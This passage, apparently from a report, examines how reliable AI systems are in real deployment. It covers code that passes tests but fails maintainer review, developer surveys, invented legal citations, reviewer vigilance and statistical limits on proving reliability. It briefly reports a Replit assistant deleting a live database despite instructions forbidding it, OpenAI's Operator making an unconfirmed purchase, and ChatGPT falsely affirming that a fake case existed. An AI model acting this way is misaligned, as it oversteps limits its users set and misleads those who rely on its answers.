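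Progress on these tasks was still fast. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could handle at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. However, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the 80% horizon may be falling behind in real work even though it has kept pace on METR's test. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this.

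*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. The longer tasks should help METR measure 50% horizons beyond 16 hours, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many very short tasks.

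## Near-correct work in use and the people who check it

Software grades most of the tests described so far, including METR's, but in ordinary work a person usually decides whether a result is good enough to use. Programming offers the best evidence on how far these two judgments differ, because researchers can run automated tests on code and then show it to the people who would have to maintain it.

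### Code that passes its tests and fails review

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and succeeds if the changed program passes the project's tests. On a live project, the author of a patch submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

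The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that without the adjustment they rejected between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

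The adjustment works if maintainers sometimes reject a good patch by chance but never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad ones, the adjusted figure overstates how well the models did. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

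- **Core function.** The patch did not solve the reported problem, or it had bugs.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch broke other parts of the program.
- **Code quality.** The code was long-winded, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed between model generations. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because much of the improvement was code that now worked but fell short on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

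Many of the rejected patches needed more than minor fixes. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there. When METR also counted model patches that reached 80% as passes, the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the automated tests.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), examined more closely what such patches lack, with METR's own staff reviewing them instead of the projects' maintainers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of its attempts. The staff reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and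 three had formatting or similar faults, but only one had a fault in its core function.

The staff estimated that these four patches would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the average time for a whole task. An almost-right patch can therefore still save time for someone able to finish it. But four patches are a very small sample. If half of all such patches were ready to merge, there would still be none in a group of four about one time in sixteen. Both projects also have higher standards for documentation and testing than many private projects.

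METR does not conclude from the larger study that models cannot write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a first review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest models in the study date from the second half of 2025, so current ones may do better.

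The study is strong evidence that the gap existed, but very weak evidence about whether it is growing. Scores on the automated tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Field data and trials with working developers

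On a live project, developers can correct a model's code before they submit it, and reviewers can ask for changes. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) report that the number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its baseline. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share later reverted (undone). By these two measures, the additional pull requests do not appear to have been worse than the earlier ones.

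When the revert rate stays flat, a team that makes twice as many changes still has twice as many to undo. If reviewers have no more time than before, each pull request also gets less than half the attention it used to. The revert rate also misses faults that nobody has noticed and small ones that a developer repairs in a later change.

People can also help while an agent is still working. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. If a success rate includes such tasks, a deployer can learn little from it about how many staff the agents require.

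Libnanews' *Developers* reports Uber's own figure that agents account for more than 70% of its pull requests, in a process where engineers still approve some steps or take over. A pull request can be one line or a thousand, so this does not mean that agents do 70% of the programming.

None of these figures show what the same developers would have produced without AI. Randomised trials can show this, but the two that Libnanews describes had opposite results. One combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Those who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed 26% more tasks a week. In the other, run by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and AI slowed them down.

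The maintainers' rejections may help explain the slowdown, because a developer who knows a project's standards has to bring working but untidy code up to them. METR considers its own result slightly less surprising for this reason. The company trials counted completed tasks, which alone do not measure software quality. All of these experiments used tools that are now well over a year old.

### What developers report

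The phrase "almost right" is common in this debate partly because of a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *Developer Survey 2025* asked which frustrations people had met when using AI tools. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common answer. Forty-five percent said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, and only 4% had met no problems.

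Stack Overflow asked developers whether they had met the problem, not how often, so the 66% is not an error rate. If a developer makes 200 requests a month and 1% of the answers are almost right, the chance of meeting at least one that month is 87%. The survey figure could therefore stay high even if models improved a lot.

The respondents counted in calculating the 66% also include people with little experience of the tools, since 23.5% said they did not use AI regularly. Among people who used AI regularly, the share who chose the "almost right" option is between 56%, if all of the other respondents chose it, and 86%, if none did.

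In 2026, Stack Overflow asked about trust in AI output and offered a different set of answers from the year before. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these results for 14,304 respondents:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
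| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers in its 2026 survey that express some trust, gets 87%, and describes this as a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is misleading because the 2025 survey offered different answers, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and 33% of respondents were on the trusting side. A developer who relies on AI code only after checking it might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 but would count as trusting in 2026.

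In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), nearly half of the respondents say their trust in AI depends on being able to check the result, and few trust it with important decisions. Developers who build with AI use it in ways that fit this caution, mainly to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Someone who knows the code well has a better chance of spotting a small fault in it. Only 20% of these developers use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the ones that customers depend on.

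Stack Overflow recruits volunteers for its survey through its own site, blog and mailing list. Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, so the answers may not represent developers in general. The large number of responses does not correct for this.

Surveys by other companies suggest that AI shifts work from writing code to checking it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. According to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 58% spend more time reviewing AI output and 42% spend more time correcting or rewriting it. Yet 76% of regular users said that AI made their coding faster. The time saved in writing could exceed the time added in review, but the survey did not measure either.

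JetBrains also found that 60% of developers with one or two years of experience rated AI solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Both groups may be right, since beginners write weaker code. But the difference also means that the people most impressed by a model's code are often the least able to find its errors.

BairesDev, a software outsourcing company, surveyed 705 developers in August 2026. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that 67% of them spent more time checking AI output and 52% spent more time fixing its mistakes. Over a year, the share of developers who used AI for at least half of their code grew from 12% to 42%. Reviews may therefore be taking longer because there is more AI code to check, not because the code is worse.

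### How thoroughly developers check

People can review every change and still miss faults if they do not understand the code. The same article summarises LeadDev's survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe, in which 82% said that people check most or all of the AI-generated code by hand. But 58% understood only the general intent of the code, and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed automated tests. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that would have passed that kind of check.

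The amount of code may be part of the reason. Half of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25%, and 67% said the changes had become larger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. Some companies respond by automating review, and about 47% of respondents said their companies have agents review code that the same systems wrote. As with majority voting, this can catch random slips, but a model that misinterpreted the task when writing the code may do so again during review.

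Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers. The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* reports that 4% of the developers fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, and 61% say it often looks correct but isn't reliable. Only 48% "fully agree" that they always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

A Japanese report on the survey, @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), presents the 48% as the share who always check. The English wording is weaker, because some of the other 52% may also have agreed, though less strongly. Sonar found that 38% consider AI code more work to review than human code. It also found that 58% use AI on mission-critical services, so unchecked code is not confined to prototypes.

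These are all developers' accounts of their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The companies behind the Sonar and BairesDev surveys also benefit if customers worry about the quality of AI code. Across the surveys, developers consistently report that near-correct code is common and that checking it takes time, but the results do not show how many faults get through.

### Invented citations in court filings

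In law, an almost-right output may be a well-argued brief that cites one nonexistent case. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they submitted several decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases in November 2025 and has grown since. It shows that the problem occurs in many courts and continued long after the first cases became widely known.

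The number of cases is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If 500 cases came from 20,000 such filings, the rate would be 2.5%; if they came from a million, it would be 0.05%. A rising count also doesn't show that models are getting worse. If AI use quadruples while the error rate halves, the number of bad filings doubles.

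The count also depends on detection. An invented citation enters the database only if an opponent, a clerk or a judge looks for the case, fails to find it, and the court then mentions this in a decision. Some invented citations go unnoticed, and lawyers withdraw or correct others before a judge rules. As courts become more suspicious, they will find a larger share of these citations, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

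Tests with a fixed set of questions avoid these problems. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which search a legal database before they answer. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, and GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

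Searching a database therefore reduced errors without eliminating them. It also changes what a lawyer has to check. Anyone, or a program, can look up whether a case exists, but someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. The 2024 tests deliberately included difficult questions, some with false premises, so their percentages do not describe current products in everyday use.

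### Whether people notice rare errors

A deployer who relies on human review needs to know what share of errors the reviewers catch, which may depend on how common the errors are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed a far larger share of the tools when few images contained one. The last column of the table below follows from the other two.

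| Images that contain a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People who rarely find a target tend to answer "nothing there" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses that the volunteers noticed at once. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that in more complicated images, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Looking for an object in a picture is quite different from reading a contract or a program, so these percentages do not carry over directly.

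Experiments with language models show that people accept wrong output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those given correct advice.

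That result shows that training did not fully protect the doctors when half of the cases contained an error, but not how they would have done with one error in a hundred cases. The *Nature* study of larger models by Zhou and colleagues, discussed earlier, also found that human supervisors overlook models' mistakes.

### Whether better systems make checkers less watchful

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua proposed in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) that people put in less effort as the AI they work with improves. Careful checking takes time, and it is useful less often when the AI is usually right. In the extreme case, a person with a better AI could make worse decisions than a person with a weaker one.

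In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Some received recommendations from an AI, whose quality varied at random. The recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the poorer one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

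This is direct evidence for the claim because the AIs were assigned at random. But the study covers only one kind of decision, and its AI predicted which candidates were suitable rather than producing text. The experiment with doctors doesn't settle whether the effect extends to language models, because it varied whether the advice was correct, not how good the doctors believed the system to be.

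Even if checkers do become less watchful, a better system does not always lead to worse results. This depends on how much the system improves and how much attention falls:

| | Errors per 100 outputs | Share that checkers catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement, before | 25 | 60% | 10 |
| Small improvement, after | 15 | 20% | 12 |
| Large improvement, before | 10 | 90% | 1 |
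| Large improvement, after | 1 | 0% | 1 |

In the first example, the improvement does harm because the checkers relax more than the system improves. In the second, the checkers stop looking altogether and the result is no worse than before. In the visual search experiment, when targets fell from 10% to 1% of images, the number missed fell by a factor of about five instead of ten. If checkers of AI output behaved the same way, each additional nine of model accuracy would reduce the errors they missed, but by less than tenfold.

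Checkers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors because those errors are harder to see as well as rarer. Sato's multiplication tests showed that larger models' errors are more often near misses, so even a checker who stays just as attentive may miss a larger share of what remains.

How alert reviewers stay also depends on how a deployer organises the work. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, both to keep targets from becoming too rare and to measure how many each screener finds. A company could do the same with deliberately faulty AI output, provided it removes the planted faults afterwards. Without such a test, most deployers cannot know what share of faults their reviewers catch. In LeadDev's survey, only 22% of respondents said their companies track defects found after release, compared with 30% whose companies track spending on AI tokens.

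### What deployers allow without review

Many deployers still keep a person in the process. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The developers thought the quality of the work was improving but still considered security and accuracy major concerns, while business leaders were less worried.

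Firms in VentureBeat's summer surveys were more permissive. In July 2026, 75% allowed AI to change production systems without human review, or planned to allow it. In August, the figure was 56%.

The 19-point fall in a month may reflect differences in who answered the surveys rather than a change in firms' policies. Different firms may have responded each time, and readers who volunteer for a technology publication's survey are not a random sample. Even with random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points if each survey covered 100 firms, and about 18 if each covered 50. VentureBeat would have to ask the same firms twice to show that they had changed their minds.

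The two percentages also include both firms that already allow unreviewed changes and firms that only plan to. If a firm postpones its plans, the total falls even though the firm's current practice stays the same. This may be why the VentureBeat figures look so different from Stack Overflow's, which describe what individual users currently do.

Spending is another sign of what deployers expect. In a separate BairesDev survey of 41 chief technology officers, 32 (78%) said they had increased investment in code review, testing and quality control. The sample is small and may include BairesDev's own customers. But in LeadDev's survey, only 14% of respondents said their companies had clear rules for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

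## How much reliability a deployment needs and how to show it

A company can gain from using a model even if the model makes mistakes and reviewers miss some of them. The gain depends on how much time the model saves, how long its work takes to check and repair, and how much the missed errors cost. Once the company knows how low the failure rate has to be, it needs evidence that the model's rate is that low.

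### When a nearly reliable model pays

Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task. If a model does it instead, the person spends v minutes checking the result. The model succeeds with probability p, and the checker misses a share m of its errors. When the checker catches an error, redoing the work takes r minutes. Each missed error costs L, which we also measure in working time. On average, using the model pays if

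v + (1 − p)(1 − m)r + (1 − p)mL < h

A task might take an hour to do or redo and ten minutes to check. If the model succeeds 90% of the time and the checker misses 30% of its errors, checking and redoing take an average of 14.2 minutes per task. This saves 45.8 minutes per task compared with working without the model, but leaves missed errors in 3% of tasks. Using the model is therefore worthwhile as long as a missed error costs less than about $1,500, which is equivalent to about 25 hours of work at $60 an hour.

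| Model's success rate | Share of errors missed | Model pays if a missed error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 25 hours |
| 99% | 30% | 275 hours |
| 99% | 60% | 138 hours |

A tenfold cut in errors raises the limit about elevenfold if checkers stay equally watchful, but only about fivefold if they become less watchful and miss twice as large a share of the errors. Such a drop in attention is plausible because people in the visual search experiment missed nearly twice as large a share of targets when targets became ten times rarer.

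Checking time can matter as much as accuracy. If the check takes 50 minutes instead of ten, the 25-hour limit falls to about three hours. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the model isn't worth using at any success rate.

The formula assumes that a person working alone makes no errors. If people make unnoticed errors in a share q of tasks, the right-hand side becomes h + qL. In the 90% example, 3% of tasks end in a missed error, so if people working alone also make unnoticed errors in at least 3% of tasks, using the model is worthwhile however large L is. A deployer therefore needs to measure the error rate of the current process as well as the model's.

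The formula also leaves out the time lost when a checker rejects correct work. And because it compares averages, it is a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the company.

### Assisted and unattended work

If nobody checks the output, v is 0 and m is 1, so the condition becomes (1 − p)L < h. The failure rate has to be below h / L, so each tenfold increase in the loss from an error requires another nine of reliability. For an hour-long task, 99% is enough if the loss from an error is less than 100 hours, and 99.9% is enough if it is less than 1,000.

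The next table shows the cheapest arrangement for the same hour-long task, depending on what a missed error costs.

| Cheapest arrangement | 90% success, 30% of errors missed | 99% success, 60% of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model works unattended | Under 3.4 hours | Under 43 hours |
| Person checks the model's work | 3.4 to 25 hours | 43 to 138 hours |
| Person does the task | Over 25 hours | Over 138 hours |

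Suppose a missed error adds 20 hours of work. With the 90% model, a task takes 50 minutes on average if someone checks the result, 60 minutes if a person does it by hand, and 120 minutes if the model works unattended. The model therefore saves time as an assistant but wastes it as a replacement. With the 99% model, unattended work takes the least time, at 12 minutes compared with 17 for checked work.

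Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They say human review has allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite imperfect reliability. They recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to production, with stricter requirements for agents that act alone.

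### How many clean trials a claim needs

After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that a model's true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A model with failure rate f passes all n trials with probability (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. Showing 99% reliability at this confidence level takes about 300 trials without a failure, 99.9% takes about 3,000, and 99.99% takes about 30,000.

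A tester can still demonstrate the claimed reliability after a failure, but it takes more trials. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

A model also has to be considerably more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A model with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. At 99.99%, the chance is 74%.

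Running 100 tasks 30 times each is weaker evidence of reliability than 3,000 independent trials. Suppose a model always fails 1% of all tasks and always solves the rest. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of including none that the model fails, and the model would then pass all 3,000 runs. If it were tested on 3,000 different tasks instead, it would have almost no chance of passing them all. The tasks also have to resemble the requests the model will receive, and each new version of the model needs a new test.

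Assisted work can supply the trials, because every output a person checks is also a test of the model. The deployer has to allow for the errors checkers miss. If they miss 60% of errors and find none in n outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 / (0.4n), so demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 7,500 outputs instead of 3,000. The deployer can estimate the share its checkers miss by planting faults, as described earlier.

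### Targets in safety-critical industries

Some industries set targets far beyond anything a deployer could test this way. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule.

| System | Failure rate | Clean testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some safety-critical aircraft equipment | 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours |
| Protection system of the proposed UK EPR nuclear reactor | 1 in a billion per demand | 3 billion demands |
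| Protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor | 1 in 10 million per demand | 30 million demands |
| Occasional safety function at SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
| US human drivers, for comparison | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. The aircraft and reactor figures come from *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. SIL 4 is the highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Rabanser and colleagues give its limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the strict end of the standard's range for functions that act only occasionally. The other end is 1 in 10,000.

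These targets cover only dangerous failures, so a deployer has to convert them before comparing them with a model's error rate. Suppose a model answers 100 requests an hour and every wrong answer is catastrophic. A target of one catastrophe per billion hours would then require eleven nines of reliability per answer, or eight if only one wrong answer in a thousand is catastrophic. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the cleaned benchmarks described earlier, had about 2.3 nines on mostly elementary questions. Newer models do better on many tests, but nobody has demonstrated anything close to eight nines.

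Most office work needs far less reliability. An unattended hour-long task on which an error would waste 500 hours requires 99.8%, which a company could demonstrate with about 1,500 error-free trials.

### Why testing runs out

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that the reliability requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate.

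In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the kinds of evidence for reliability they had considered. Besides direct testing, engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures decline as they fix faults, calculate the benefit of redundant parts, or point to good engineering practice. Each kind supports claims only up to some level of reliability. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these still fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

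A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely should conclude, after n clean trials, that the next n have only about a 50% chance of all being clean. To be confident of a billion hours without failure, an engineer would need a clean record much longer than that, or strong evidence of another kind.

Other authors often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini reject this, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By 2011, faster computers had made it practical to run far more simulated tests. The main doubt is then whether the tests are realistic and graded correctly. Testers of language models meet this problem early, since a benchmark with wrong answer keys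 for 2% of its questions cannot demonstrate 99.9% reliability.

Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults because they think such figures encourage self-delusion. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators are right to certify aircraft software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that settling this disagreement requires asking which practices lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probability. If the evidence supports only limited confidence, they would rather say so and let society decide whether the risk is acceptable.

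According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends statistical testing to validate SIL 4 software, but also states that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the argument to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

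Showing that a car is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to observe enough deaths to measure a small difference. If the car's death rate were 20% lower, showing this would take roughly seven billion miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some claims would need hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

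### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer to each query was bad. They instead estimated the probability p that the model would give a bad answer to that query. A query that has just received a good answer may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of a bad one, so these probabilities show how close the model is to failing. The method has four steps:

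1. Estimate p for each test query, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular bad answer from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

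On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, where p is that query's chance of producing a bad answer. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−6 chance and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 has about a 0.2% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no bad answers.

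Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method based on the average query was too low 72% of the time.

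A tenfold error is one nine of reliability, the difference between 99.9% and 99.99%, so developers can use these forecasts to spot a problem but not to show that a system is safe. The forecasts are also based on only ten queries and assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers. Someone has to decide in advance which bad behaviour to look for. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific answer or keyword, which takes little compute. But for a long agent task with many ways to fail, a tester might have to run each task tens of thousands of times to measure a one-in-10,000 risk.

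The method needs fewer queries because it assumes a particular shape for the rare end of the distribution. A small test can't confirm that shape, just as METR's data could not show which curve gives the right 99% horizon.

### Handing over uncertain cases

A deployer can add nines without a better model by sending the cases that are most likely to go wrong to a person. If a share a of the cases contains a share d of the errors, the failure rate on the remaining cases is

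(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − a)

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and the least confident 20% of its answers contain 80% of its errors. If those answers go to people for review, the model's failure rate on the rest is 1.25%, a gain of 0.6 nines. One in five of the answers people review contains an error, compared with one in twenty across all the model's answers. The higher error rate should also help reviewers stay alert.

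If the model's confidence predicts its errors no better than chance, the share of errors handed over (d) equals the share of cases handed over (a), and the failure rate on the remaining cases does not change. Handing over 10% of the cases adds a full nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in that failure rate, only if those cases contain 91% of the errors. Most agents in the Princeton tests were far too poor at telling their successes from their failures to achieve this.

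If a model fails mostly on tasks it never solves, as GPT-6 Astra did on office tasks, a deployer can use a fixed rule instead of confidence to route the kinds of request it fails on.

### Checkers, tools and permissions

Programs can check some outputs more cheaply than people can, and unlike people, they don't miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For example, a program can recompute an invoice total or look up whether a court case exists. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model on their customer-service tasks. A deployer could avoid many of these errors by having ordinary software calculate the amount.

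The gain from a checker depends on what share of the errors it can detect. Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks and 60% of those failures are arithmetic mistakes. A perfect arithmetic checker cuts the failure rate to 0.4%, a gain of only 0.4 nines. Making the checker faster or running it twice would not lower the rate further.

False alarms also matter more as models improve. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 outputs, and a checker catches 90% of errors but wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. The checker then raises about eleven false alarms for each error it catches, and the people reviewing its alarms may start to ignore them.

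Another advantage of small checkers is that engineers can sometimes give good reasons to believe a short program has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini think such evidence is particularly useful for systems that pair a complex part with a simple one. If the complex part fails on 1% of requests, and there is a 1% chance that the simple part is faulty, the probability that both fail on a given request is at most 1 in 10,000. The two figures can be multiplied because whether the simple part is faultless doesn't depend on the request. But the simple part must be able to block every harmful action. A short program can realistically enforce a spending limit, but not catch every harmful error in a legal argument.

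Limits on what a system may do reduce L, the loss from an error. In unattended work, cutting L tenfold helps as much as adding another nine of reliability. For example, if a cap on refunds reduces the loss from the worst mistake from 500 hours of work to 50, a 99% reliable model that was unsuitable for an unattended hour-long task becomes suitable. In exchange, staff have to handle the larger refunds.

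Software should enforce these limits, because a written instruction depends on the model obeying it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The assistant could not have done so if the software had withheld permission to delete the database. In another incident, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's required confirmation.

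### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers often improve reliability by running several components and taking a majority vote. If three models each fail with probability f and their errors are independent, the majority vote fails with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³ in the worst case, where wrong answers always agree. The last column below assumes instead that half of each model's failures occur on requests that all three get wrong.

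| Failure rate of each model | Vote of three, independent errors | Vote of three, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.05% |

If three models are each 99% reliable and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is about 99.97% reliable. If half of each model's failures are shared by all three, voting can at most halve the failure rate, however reliable the models are.

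Measurements suggest that models make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared models on multiple-choice questions and on rating résumés. Pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. This is expected of related models, such as two Llama models that gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.9% of such questions.

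More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which makes combining the best models a less promising way to reach very high reliability. Errors in the test's answer key could explain part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer, and the test will count it as a shared mistake. This affects accurate models most, because wrong keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

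*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Correlated errors limited the vote's accuracy. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. With independent errors, 15 models with an average accuracy of only 70% would have reached about 95% by voting.

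For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have cut the best model's error rate by a factor of six. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from grounding answers in sources, because no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover that knowledge. The vote shows this only for a simple majority. A deployer who has some questions with known answers could use them to give the better models more weight, and should then do at least about as well as the best model.

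Some errors would remain even if a deployment could always pick the best model for each question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to a question. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100% across the 160 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

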